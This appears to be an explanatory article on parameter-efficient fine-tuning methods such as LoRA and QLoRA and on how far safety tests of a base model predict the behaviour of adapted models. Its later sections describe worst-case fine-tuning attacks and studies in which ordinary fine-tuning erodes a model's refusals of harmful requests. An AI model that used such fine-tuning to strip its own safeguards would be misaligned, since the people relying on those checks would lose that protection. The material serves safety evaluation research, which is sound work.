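# Fine-tuning base models with LoRA and related methods, and what base-model evaluation can say about downstream risk

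## What a base model is, how it is adapted and what is in dispute

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most organisations that use one take a general model that someone else has trained, train it a little further on their own material, and use the result. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) called such general models "foundation models", meaning models trained on broad data that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. They chose "foundation" because they saw such a model as incomplete in itself, a common basis that others build on by adapting it.

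Developers run most safety tests on the general model, before anyone adapts it. The dispute is over how much those tests reveal about the models people end up using.

A hospital software company, for example, might want a program that turns a doctor's rough jottings into a finished clinical note. It could start with an open-weight chat model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download and modify. It would then train the model further on several thousand pairs of jottings and finished notes, and sell the result. The maker of the chat model is the upstream developer, and the software company is the downstream developer.

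### From weights to a finished product

A language model is a neural network, made up of many layers of simple processing units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and a large model has billions of weights. During training, the model makes a prediction, and the training program measures the error and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it. Everything the model has learned is stored in the weights, so anyone who has the file of weights can change how the model behaves.

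The first and by far the most expensive stage is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting pre-trained checkpoint has absorbed a great deal of information but has not been trained to answer people. A user who types a question may get back a list of similar questions, since that is a plausible continuation of the text.

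Instruction training teaches the checkpoint to answer requests. The developer trains it on example requests paired with good replies, then usually applies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and the training program rewards the kind they prefer. Safety training uses the same methods, but the examples include harmful requests and the program rewards refusals of those requests. The model that the hospital supplier downloads has had both instruction and safety training.

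The supplier's own step is fine-tuning. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (2024), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes this as further training on a smaller, tailored dataset. As before, the training program feeds in a doctor's jottings, compares the model's output with the finished note, and adjusts the model. Full fine-tuning may change every weight. A small company would more likely choose a cheap method such as LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added numbers. With either method, the program corrects only errors in clinical notes. Unless the supplier adds safety examples, nothing in the training rewards the model for continuing to refuse what it refused before.

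In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) describe fine-tuning as a routine procedure for ordinary users, and think most well-intentioned developers are probably unaware that they are deploying a model with reduced safety. The problem extends beyond open-weight models, because by early 2024 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies had offered or announced services that let customers fine-tune models whose weights stay private.

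The term "base model" causes confusion because it has two meanings. Many researchers use it for the product of pre-training, before any instruction or safety training. Others use it for the model that a developer releases, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it both ways in a single table. Here it has the sense Stanford HAI gives it, a model "before customization by the user". The base model is therefore the model as its developer released it, including any safety training, and "pre-trained checkpoint" always means the model that has only learned to predict text. In the hospital case, the base model is the chat model and the adapted model is the note-writer. The distinction matters because a pre-trained checkpoint has few refusals to lose, so a study that starts from one measures something different from a study that starts from a safety-trained chat model.

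### How developers measure safety

The usual safety test is simple in outline. Evaluators write a list of harmful test requests, send each one to the model and grade the answers. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, a software library for measuring and repairing the effects of fine-tuning, average this rate over seven sets of test requests:

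mean refusal rate = (RR₁ + RR₂ + … + RR₇) / 7

where each RR is the refusal rate on one set. They warn against reading the average as a complete measure of safety. A model that refused everything would score 100% and be useless. They therefore report separately how often a model turns down harmless requests that merely sound alarming. In a hospital that second figure matters a good deal, since a doctor who asks what dose of paracetamol is lethal has an excellent reason to ask.

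Refusal is also a crude yes-or-no measure. An answer can open with an apology and then comply, or agree to help and then produce nonsense. A harmfulness score is meant to capture this by grading how far an answer complies and how usable it is. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), for example, scores answers to a set of patient-facing test questions from 1 to 5 and counts 1 and 2 as safe.

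A test can produce thousands of answers, too many for people to read, so evaluators generally use an automated judge, which is another language model given written grading instructions. In that medical study, the judge's verdicts of safe or unsafe matched those of clinicians on 88.8% of a sample. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.73. That agreement is respectable, but the judge and the clinicians still disagreed on about one answer in nine, which matters when the reported effect of fine-tuning is a few percentage points.

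A capability benchmark measures what a model is able to do, typically through exam questions with known answers. It does not measure whether the model will refuse a request, and capability and refusal can change independently. Seth and colleagues note that fine-tuning on harmless medical, legal or coding data steers a model toward the new field and can weaken its refusals. A supplier that checked only medical knowledge and the quality of the notes would not notice the weaker refusals.

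The supplier often cannot look up how the base model was tested, so it cannot repeat the tests. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Nearly all (99.6%) came with a model card, the standard descriptive document, and 75.2% had fields specific to safety. But the safety sections often contained only general disclaimers, such as a warning that the model may generate harmful content, with no description of the test procedure or the failures the developer had observed.

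### From a test score to a risk

These scores do not measure risk, which also depends on who uses the model, where, and with what protection around it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) distinguish four factors in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. These are the model's capabilities, the setting in which someone deploys it, the people or faults that could set off harm, and society's capacity to absorb the damage. A change of setting can alter the risk even when the model's capabilities stay the same.

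Suppose one hospital uses the note-writer to draft notes that doctors read and sign before they enter the record, while another connects the same model to a website where patients ask questions at night. The weights and test scores are identical, but an invented dose is far more likely to hurt someone in the second hospital. The supplier can also change the risk by adding filters or restricting who logs in. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026), a study of medical models, concludes that testing before deployment cannot guarantee safety by itself and calls for clinician oversight, set routes for escalating problems and periodic re-evaluation.

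Performance on tests before deployment does not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world, even if nobody has fine-tuned the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evaluation gap". Fine-tuning adds a separate gap, between the base model and the adapted one.

### Three claims that people run together

Critics of base-model testing often say that it cannot establish downstream safety. This claim can mean at least three things, some much stronger than others.

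M stands for the base model and *a* for one way of adapting it, meaning a particular combination of dataset, training method and settings. The adapted model is *a*(M), and S(M) and S(*a*(M)) are the two models' scores on the same safety test.

- **Coverage.** There are too many possible adaptations for anyone to measure S(*a*(M)) for all of them in advance.
- **Prediction.** S(M) is a poor guide to S(*a*(M)).
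- **Bounding.** No test of M, however designed, yields a ceiling U such that the risk from *a*(M) stays below U for every adaptation *a* that someone might make. The test may itself involve fine-tuning M.

The coverage claim depends mostly on how many adaptations are possible, what testing them costs, and whether a small sample can represent the rest. The upstream developer cannot test the note-writer, which does not exist yet and will learn from confidential records that the developer will never see. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that even one standard fine-tuning attack can vary in its learning rate, number of steps and algorithm, and that the contents of the dataset also matter a great deal. Testing every combination would cost too much. Even testing one adaptation properly is expensive, since Fraser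 and colleagues argue that a robust estimate requires several rounds of fine-tuning, answering and grading over a range of settings. Casper and colleagues report that nobody yet has a general understanding of which attack configurations a tester needs and which are redundant.

Even if the coverage claim is true, little follows from it. Car makers test the cars they sell by crashing a few others of the same design, which works because the cars are alike. The prediction claim concerns whether adapted models are similar enough to their base model for testing the base model to work in the same way.

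Average safety can fall after fine-tuning even when base-model scores predict adapted-model scores very well. If fine-tuning on clinical notes lowered every model's refusal rate by exactly twenty points, a buyer could work out each adapted score by subtraction, and would still do best to start from the base model with the highest score. The claim that base-model scores predict poorly would be supported if the changes varied widely across many pairs of base and adapted models, on the same test, with enough repeats to rule out noise. A single pair in which refusals fell sharply would show little more than that large changes can happen.

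Changes in opposite directions are stronger evidence. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that medical fine-tuning consistently improved safety in the UltraMedical models and worsened it in Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) reports large and often contradictory changes across 100 models. Even so, a base score that predicts badly alone might predict well when combined with facts about the training data and method. The prediction claim concerns the scores that developers now publish, and it could remain true but matter much less if forecasting improves.

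The bounding claim is far stronger, since it covers tests that nobody has invented yet. The obvious candidate for a bound is worst-case fine-tuning, in which evaluators train the model to be as harmful as they can make it. Tse and colleagues recommend this before any open-weight release. They argue that ordinary question-and-answer tests give only a lower limit on how badly a model could behave, and that attacks on the weights give a tighter upper limit. The result isn't strictly an upper limit, though, because someone with better data or more computing power than the evaluators might make the model behave worse.

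Downstream developers can also add things that were never in the weights. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model that had learned almost nothing about biological threats could still answer questions on the subject effectively when given a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. Upstream testers could allow for this by supplying such documents during the test, but only for additions they had thought of.

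The bounding claim could only be supported by a theoretical argument that covers all tests or, more weakly, by repeated cases in which an adapted model did worse than a careful worst-case test had allowed. An upper limit on risk that held up against determined attempts by outsiders to exceed it would be evidence against the claim. One such limit for a single danger, such as help with making a pathogen, would refute the claim in its general form, but it would not assure the hospital about wrong doses.

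### The case for testing upstream

There is a good case for concentrating tests on the base model, even if the coverage claim is true. If thousands of products are built on one model, one thorough evaluation serves them all, and small companies don't each have to pay for their own. The upstream developer also tends to have the necessary specialists. A firm that writes hospital software is unlikely to employ anyone who can judge whether an answer about culturing a virus would help an attacker.

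Some faults originate in the base model. Tse and colleagues note that when a large share of applications are built on a few open models, those applications share the models' biases and weaknesses. Repairs after release work poorly because an update helps only the downstream developers who install it, and nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Upstream testing gives the developer a last chance to stop a release. It can also prompt the developer to remove hazardous material from the pre-training data, and fine-tuning cannot restore a capability that the model never acquired, although it might teach the capability from scratch.

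A stronger version of the case is that a model should not count as high risk at all if its provider has installed guardrails against high-risk instructions. Stanford HAI rejects this argument, saying that fine-tuning services are fundamentally at odds with those guardrails. The argument works only if the guardrails survive adaptation, which the prediction claim puts in doubt. The modest version does not require them to survive, at least where the danger comes from the model's knowledge.

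When the risk comes from how a model behaves, the downstream developer can have more relevant expertise than the upstream one. Seth and colleagues argue that the developer who did the fine-tuning is typically best placed to measure the change, because it exists only in the deployed model. The note-writer inherits most of the chat model's knowledge of pathogens, which the upstream developer can test far better than the supplier could. But whether the note-writer will agree with a patient who proposes to double a dose of blood thinner depends partly on the supplier's training data, and only the supplier has the finished model to test.

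## How LoRA and other parameter-efficient methods change a model

Like LoRA, most parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) methods leave the base model's weights frozen, but an adapted model may still differ substantially from the base model that evaluators tested, depending on how large a change the added parameters can make. The low cost of these methods also affects how many adapted versions of one base model people produce.

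### LoRA step by step

Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices, or grids of numbers. The model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector, or list of numbers. Each matrix W multiplies an incoming vector x to produce an outgoing vector Wx. Full fine-tuning changes W to W + ΔW, where ΔW is a matrix of the same size that holds the change to every weight.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, the Microsoft paper that introduced the method, guessed that a useful ΔW could be much simpler than its size suggests. They replaced it with the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the output becomes

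h = Wx + (α/r)BAx

If W has d rows and k columns, then A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns. The developer chooses the rank r, which is small, typically between 8 and 64. A reduces the input vector to r numbers, B expands those into d numbers, and the model adds the result to the ordinary output of W. The constant α scales this addition.

Training then runs as follows:

1. The developer freezes W, fills A with random numbers and sets every entry of B to zero. BA is therefore zero, and the model starts out behaving exactly like the base model.
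2. The training program runs some examples through the model and measures the error.
3. It works out which small changes to A and B would reduce the error, and makes them. W stays as it was.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the developer stops the run.

Only one of the two matrices can start at zero. Each matrix's gradient is proportional to the other matrix, so if both started at zero, training would never change either. When B starts at zero, the first step changes only B, and A begins to change once B is nonzero.

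Dividing by the rank, r, keeps the first updates about the same size at any rank. In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and others at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab found the early learning curves at different ranks so similar that they worried a bug was making the program ignore the rank setting.

The developer must also decide which matrices to update. Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with two main parts each. The attention matrices control how the model combines information from different tokens, and the feed-forward network, or MLP, then processes each token separately. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices, and in most experiments only two of the four in each layer.

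The saving is easy to work out for a model with about seven billion weights, in which a typical attention matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns:

- The full matrix has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights.
- At rank 8, A and B have 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 numbers each, or 65,536 together. That is 0.39% of the full matrix.
- Two such matrices in each of 32 layers make 64 updates, with 4,194,304 trained numbers in all.
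- At 16 bits (two bytes) per number, the adapter file takes up about 8.4 MB. The base model takes up about 14 GB.

After training, the developer can keep the adapter as a separate file and have the program add its contribution as the model runs, or compute W + (α/r)BA once and save the result as an ordinary set of weights. The merged model runs as fast as the base model. Anyone who kept the adapter can recover W by subtracting (α/r)BA from the merged weights.

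For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues used LoRA to cut the file stored for each task from 350 GB to 35 MB. A hundred adapted versions would need about 354 GB, including one shared copy of GPT-3, compared with about 35 TB for full fine-tuning. Training memory also fell from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, because the optimizer no longer had to store data for the frozen weights.

### Few directions, but no limit on size

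The rank limits how many independent directions the update can have. It does not limit how far the update can push in each of them. A matrix with three rows and three columns is enough to show the difference. Take a rank-1 update with α/r equal to 1:

```
B = [1]     A = [1  1  -2]     BA = [1  1  -2]
    [2]                             [2  2  -4]
    [3]                             [3  3  -6]
```

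Training six numbers has changed all nine entries of the grid. But the changes aren't independent, because every row of BA is a multiple of A. For any input vector, the update can only add a multiple of (1, 2, 3) to the output.

Suppose W is the identity matrix, which returns any vector unchanged. The input (1, 0, 0) gave (1, 0, 0) before fine-tuning and gives (2, 2, 3) after it. The input (1, 1, 1) still gives (1, 1, 1), because A turns it into 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. If training makes B a hundred times larger, the first input gives (101, 200, 300). The update still has rank 1 and the file is the same size, but the original output is a tiny part of the new one.

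Hu and colleagues found a less extreme version of this in GPT-3. They measured the size of a matrix as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. One attention matrix from the middle of the model had a size of 61.95, and its trained rank-4 update had a size of 6.91, about a ninth as large. In the directions that the update used, however, the original matrix had a size of only 0.32, so the update was about 21.5 times as strong there. With a rank-64 update the same ratio was about 1.9, so the lower-rank update had the more concentrated effect.

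*LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* suggests that the update amplifies features the model had learned but pre-training had not emphasised. This is useful to a developer who wants to bring out a dormant skill. It also means that the share of parameters trained, such as 0.39%, is a poor guide to how far behaviour can move. An update can also weaken behaviour that was reliable in the base model, and refusals are a likely example.

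### Other ways to train a small part

LoRA is the most popular PEFT method, but downstream developers can also use several others. The methods differ in which parameters they train and where in the model those parameters act.

**Bottleneck adapters** are small extra layers. Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, inserted two into each transformer layer, one after the attention part and one after the feed-forward part. Each adapter reduces a vector of d numbers to m numbers, applies a simple non-linear function, expands the result back to d numbers and adds it to the original vector. Each has 2md + d + m trained parameters. For d = 4,096 and m = 8, the total is 69,640, close to the figure for a rank-8 LoRA update. The adapter's weights start near zero, so at first it passes its input through almost unchanged.

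On GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests, bottleneck adapters scored 80.0 on average, against 80.4 for full fine-tuning. Adapters have a non-linear function in the middle, so they cannot be folded into W as a LoRA update can. The model has to run them as additional steps, which Hu and colleagues found made GPT-2 21% to 30% slower on single short requests.

The name "adapter" causes some confusion because it has also come to mean the trained file that any of these methods produces. *Adapters* (2023), which describes a software library, uses the word for the whole family of methods and defines it by parameter efficiency and modularity.

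**Prefix tuning** leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a sequence of vectors that later tokens can attend to as if they were tokens at the start of the text. In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) trained only 0.1% as many parameters as full fine-tuning and got comparable results when they had plenty of data.

**Prompt tuning** is a simpler version that places trained vectors only at the model's input, before the user's words. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) found in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* that it fell short of full fine-tuning on smaller models but matched it on models with billions of parameters. The files can be very small. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to PEFT methods, reports that performance on one model stopped improving at about 20,000 trained numbers. The trained vectors take up space that the user's text could otherwise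 fill. They also need not match actual words, so nobody can inspect them by reading them like a written instruction.

**IA3** rescales activations that the model already produces. In *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022), Liu, Tam and colleagues trained vectors that multiply these internal activations element by element. An entry of 1 leaves an activation unchanged, 0.5 halves it and 0 switches it off.

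**QLoRA** trains the same A and B as LoRA but stores the frozen base model in a compressed form. Ordinary LoRA holds the whole base model in memory at 16 bits per weight. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) rounded each frozen weight to one of 16 values, which takes 4 bits, and spaced those values to suit the bell-shaped distribution that trained weights usually have. To use a matrix, the program converts its weights back to 16 bits, multiplies, and adds the LoRA contribution, which stays at 16 bits throughout.

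Full fine-tuning of a model with 65 billion weights required more than 780 GB of graphics memory. Fine-tuning the same model with QLoRA required less than 48 GB, which fits on one professional graphics card. After 24 hours of training on that card, the resulting chatbot reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score on a chat benchmark of the time. By 2026, fine-tuning on a single card was routine, and *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) describes QLoRA as making it possible to fine-tune models with several billion weights on a single commodity card.

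QLoRA also complicates testing slightly. It rounds the frozen model's weights, which changes nearly all of them a little, so the model under the adapter is not quite the one the upstream developer released. Dettmers and colleagues found no loss of performance compared with 16-bit training, but that finding is about task performance.

### How much LoRA can learn

Hu and colleagues reported that LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on GPT-3. On a task that turns questions into database queries, the best LoRA run scored 74.0% and full fine-tuning scored 73.8%. Even LoRA with rank 1 scored 73.4%. Hu and colleagues did not expect such low ranks to work for every task, and gave the example of a task in a language the model had not seen in pre-training.

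Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, used harder training material. They took the pre-trained Llama-2-7B and trained it on programming or mathematics, using either up to 20 billion tokens of raw text (continued pre-training) or a much smaller set of questions and answers (instruction fine-tuning). For each method they searched for the best learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. They then measured the new skill with coding or maths problems, and the old skills with multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science. Higher scores are better in every column.

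| Training | New skill: full fine-tuning | New skill: LoRA | Old skills: full fine-tuning | Old skills: LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 0.263 | 0.224 | 0.545 | 0.617 |
| Code, questions and answers | 0.497 | 0.498 | 0.414 | 0.509 |
| Maths, raw text | 0.293 | 0.203 | 0.613 | 0.616 |
| Maths, questions and answers | 0.642 | 0.634 | 0.559 | 0.567 |

The LoRA figures are for rank 256, except the 0.509, which is for rank 64. The new-skill and old-skill scores in the same row can come from different points in training.

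LoRA clearly learned less than full fine-tuning from raw text. When trained on questions and answers, it nearly caught up, but only at ranks much higher than most people used. On code, rank 16 scored 0.358 and rank 64 scored 0.417 after four passes through the data, while rank 256 reached 0.498. Biderman and colleagues also found that in continued pre-training on code, full fine-tuning made changes with ranks 10 to 100 times higher than those of a typical LoRA update. So the low-rank guess behind LoRA does not describe what full fine-tuning does there, although a good low-rank solution might still exist.

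Thinking Machines Lab then investigated when LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning. The team varied the rank from 1 to 512, searched for the best learning rate in every condition and compared prediction error on Llama and Qwen models. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets if it was applied to all the layers, especially the feed-forward ones, and the adapter had enough capacity for the information in the dataset. Adapters that ran out of capacity kept learning, but more slowly.

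These results showed that the early practice of adapting only the attention matrices, as Hu and colleagues had done, was a poor choice. An attention-only adapter with 0.25 billion trained parameters did worse than a feed-forward-only adapter with 0.24 billion. Dettmers and colleagues had already found that LoRA needed to cover every layer to match full fine-tuning, and Biderman and colleagues had found most of the gains in the feed-forward part. The best learning rate for LoRA was also about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so comparisons that used the same rate for both put one method at a disadvantage.

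The finding that LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning is also limited to very large datasets and to ranks too low for the material. It does not generally hold for the amounts of data that downstream developers normally have. In some of the experiments, however, large batch sizes hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and a higher rank didn't help.

Thinking Machines Lab found that a rank-1 adapter was enough to match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning. A maths run with 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each gives 320,000 attempts. If each attempt yields one bit of information, right or wrong, the adapter has to absorb 320,000 bits, and a rank-1 adapter for an eight-billion-weight Llama model already has three million trained numbers. In a larger experiment, models trained with LoRA and with full fine-tuning both developed habits such as backtracking and checking their own work.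 Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide for users of its training software, reproduced the basic result with a rank-1 adapter on a three-billion-weight model, whose average reward followed the same curve as with full fine-tuning.

In a test similar to the hospital example, Baseten (2025), which sells AI infrastructure, fine-tuned a model to write clinical notes, using up to 30,000 examples of roughly 6,000 tokens each. LoRA at ranks 1 and 4 began to do worse than full fine-tuning at 30,000 examples, while rank 8 and above matched it. A supplier with several thousand pairs of jottings and notes therefore has little reason to pay for full fine-tuning.

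LoRA saves less computation than memory. For a square matrix with N rows, a training step takes about 3N² multiplications with full fine-tuning and 2N² + 6Nr with LoRA of rank r. With N = 4,096 and r = 8, LoRA needs about 67% as many multiplications as full fine-tuning. Actual running times depend on the software, and Biderman and colleagues found that standard implementations of LoRA tended to train more slowly than full fine-tuning.

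### How much LoRA makes a model forget

Researchers call the loss of earlier abilities during further training "forgetting". In the table above, LoRA always caused less forgetting, by a wide margin on code but very little on maths. A method that reliably preserved the base model's behaviour would make tests of that model a better guide to the fine-tuned version.

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, confirmed that LoRA usually forgets less, even when both methods do equally well on the new task. They also found exceptions and a likely cause. They used singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into directions and gives each a strength. After full fine-tuning, the strongest directions in a matrix closely resembled the original ones. After LoRA, some of the strongest directions, which they call "intruder dimensions", resembled none of the originals.

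"LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning: An Illusion of Equivalence" compared the ten strongest directions in each fine-tuned weight matrix with every direction in the original matrix. It counted a direction as an intruder if its closest match fell below a set similarity threshold. LoRA models had many intruders, except at very high ranks, and fully fine-tuned models had almost none. In one set of runs, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting and no significant correlation with accuracy on the new task.

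A correlation like that could arise because longer or rougher training increases both, so Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened the top intruder in each matrix of the trained models. In a Llama model trained on maths, reducing these intruders to 30% of their strength reversed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. Weakening an original direction of similar strength made forgetting worse. This is good evidence that the intruders cause at least part of the forgetting.

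High learning rates produced more intruder dimensions, and at the highest rates LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning did. LoRA models also forgot much more with the constant α fixed at 8 than with α set to twice the rank, although they learned the new task equally well. A buyer who knows only that a supplier used LoRA and that the product performs its intended task therefore can't tell how much else has changed.

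The evidence on repeated fine-tuning is mixed. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained a small model on six tasks in a row, merging each LoRA update into the model before starting the next task. Intruder dimensions accumulated, and performance on earlier tasks fell faster than with full fine-tuning. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) found the opposite on different tasks with BERT, another small model. Average forgetting was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA. But LoRA's final accuracy was also lower, 59.5% against 64.5%, so there was less accuracy to lose.

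A more basic problem, raised by Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, is that Biderman and colleagues compared each method at the learning rate that taught the new task best. A developer can also lower the rate for full fine-tuning, so that the model learns a little less and forgets less. When Liu, Wang and Zhang compared the methods across a range of rates, every LoRA model had a fully fine-tuned counterpart that had learned at least as much and forgotten less, but only if full fine-tuning used the same optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) as pre-training. They reproduced the earlier result when they kept only the best learning rate for each method, so the two studies' data are consistent and the disagreement is over which comparison is fair.

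*KV-Cache Patching* (2026) supports the same conclusion. In one test on a Qwen model, LoRA needed a learning rate about eight times that of full fine-tuning to behave similarly. LoRA's reputation for gentleness may therefore come partly from comparisons whose settings made full fine-tuning change the model more.

LoRA still performs well in many practical comparisons. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning on maths with full fine-tuning cut a 14-billion-weight model's score on a test of its reasoning mode from 0.458 to 0.222, while a LoRA run on a model of the same size stayed at the base level. The fully fine-tuned checkpoint could look fine when it answered without the reasoning mode, so a tester who used only that setting could have missed the drop.

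*Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (Li, Lu and Liu, 2026) compared six PEFT methods, tuning the learning rate for each and repeating the training three times. The methods often reached similar task scores but differed more consistently in how much the model forgot, and plain LoRA limited forgetting most reliably. Plain LoRA still causes some forgetting, which in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) had reached about 5.5 percentage points by the time maths performance peaked. That paper and *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) each reduced forgetting by adding a different penalty during training. In both cases the model also learned the new material better, which suggests that low-rank training doesn't have to cause as much forgetting as it usually does.

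Many published comparisons are too weak to settle such differences. Li and colleagues reviewed 64 papers that proposed PEFT methods. Only nine documented repeated training runs for both the new method and its main rival, and seven documented a proper choice of learning rate for each. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) tuned plain LoRA and nine variants with equal care, and the best results were all within 1–2% of each other. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) shows how larger gaps can arise. One variant beat plain LoRA by 64.06 to 52.82 on school maths at a very low learning rate, but its advantage shrank at rates that suited plain LoRA.

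At ordinary settings, LoRA probably disturbs a model's existing abilities less than full fine-tuning. Low rank does not guarantee this, and a careful developer can get the same benefit from full fine-tuning. Nearly all of these figures measure general knowledge and language ability, so they cannot replace a safety test.

### Many small files on one base model

The size and price of adapters are most relevant to the coverage claim, that there are too many possible adaptations for anyone to test in advance. A thousand of the rank-8 adapters from the example above would take up 8.4 GB, less than one copy of the base model. Dettmers and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models for one paper. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) describes a growing public stock of LoRA files that people can download from the model-sharing sites Hugging Face and Civitai without training anything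 themselves.

Adapters are also easy to swap. A server can hold one copy of the base model and many adapters in memory, and use a different adapter for each request in the same batch. The supplier in the hospital example might train one adapter per hospital, to match each hospital's way of writing notes. Forty hospitals would then share one machine and one set of frozen weights, but each would use a different model. Testing the base model covers what the forty models have in common, but results from one hospital's model may not hold for another's.

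People can combine adapters too. Mao, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models*, describe a line of research that mixes several LoRA files to handle new tasks. The simplest way is to add the updates together:

W + s₁B₁A₁ + s₂B₂A₂

where s₁ and s₂ set the strength of each. A hundred adapters make 4,950 possible pairs, before anyone chooses the strengths or adds a third. Testing each adapter separately does not settle how a pair will behave, because the model passes the combined signal through many non-linear layers, and the effect of two updates together need not equal the sum of their separate effects.

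Testers who have the adapter as a separate file can switch it off to recover the base model exactly, run the same test with and without it, and attribute the difference to the fine-tuning. If the supplier publishes only the merged model, an outsider has to find the right version of the base model before making that comparison.

An adapter's effect, however, depends on the weights of the model it is applied to. If the upstream developer releases a new version of the chat model with better refusals, the forty hospital adapters will still load onto it without error as long as the matrices have kept their shapes. The supplier will then have forty new models, each combining an adapter and a chat model that were not trained together.

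## Theory: why a base model's test results leave its adapted behaviour open

A safety test of a base model measures its behaviour with one set of weights. Each of the forty hospital models has a different set, the base weights plus its own update. When the upstream developer ran the test, the notes later used to train those updates may not have existed, and nobody had chosen the rank, the learning rate or the length of training.

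Predicting an adapted model's score from the base model's score requires knowing how the update moves the weights and how quickly refusals change along the way, and the base model's score provides neither. With enough data and computing power, a downstream developer could in principle use full fine-tuning to turn the base model into any other model with the same architecture, including one that refuses nothing. Real fine-tuning runs are far shorter, and several groups have tried to work out what a short run on harmless data does to refusals.

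### Two models with the same perfect score

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and tends to pick the token with the highest one. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a refusal margin at the first token of an answer as the highest logit among tokens that typically begin a refusal, minus the highest among tokens that begin a compliant answer. A positive margin means the model leans towards refusing.

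Suppose model A has a margin of 0.1 on every harmful prompt and model B has a margin of 5. Both always pick the highest-scoring token, and the same fine-tuning lowers every margin by 1.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Margin before fine-tuning | 0.1 | 5 |
| Refusal rate before | 100% | 100% |
| Margin after a shift of 1 | −0.9 | 4 |
| Refusal rate after | 0% | 100% |

The models have identical refusal rates before fine-tuning, so one model's later failure can't be predicted from those rates. In a real model, both the margin and the shift vary from prompt to prompt, and refusals would usually disappear more gradually.

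Something similar happens in practice. In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave safety training to two pre-trained checkpoints, Llama-2 and Mistral, using either 22,500 or 65,600 examples. All four resulting models complied with 0% of harmful test requests. After the same further training on school maths problems, their compliance rates ranged from 11% to 47%.

Perin and colleagues also made a model's safety training hold up better under fine-tuning, while its score before fine-tuning stayed about as low. They took the change that safety training had made to each weight matrix and amplified its strongest directions, which is roughly like turning model A into model B. They then fine-tuned the original and amplified models on Dolly, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers. Afterwards, the original model complied with 52% of harmful requests and the amplified one with 7%.

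### Measuring margins instead of refusals

Evaluators could measure margins directly if they have access to the logits, or estimate them roughly by repeated sampling if they don't. If the model chooses between only two tokens, a margin of *m* gives a refusal probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which is 52% for model A and 99.3% for model B. A tester who asked each question twenty times would notice the difference. Telling a margin of 5 from a margin of 10 would take hundreds of attempts, because a model with either margin would almost always refuse.

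Another option is to disturb the weights and see what happens. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, define a robustness gap as

Rob(θ) = average of f(θ + ρv) − f(θ)

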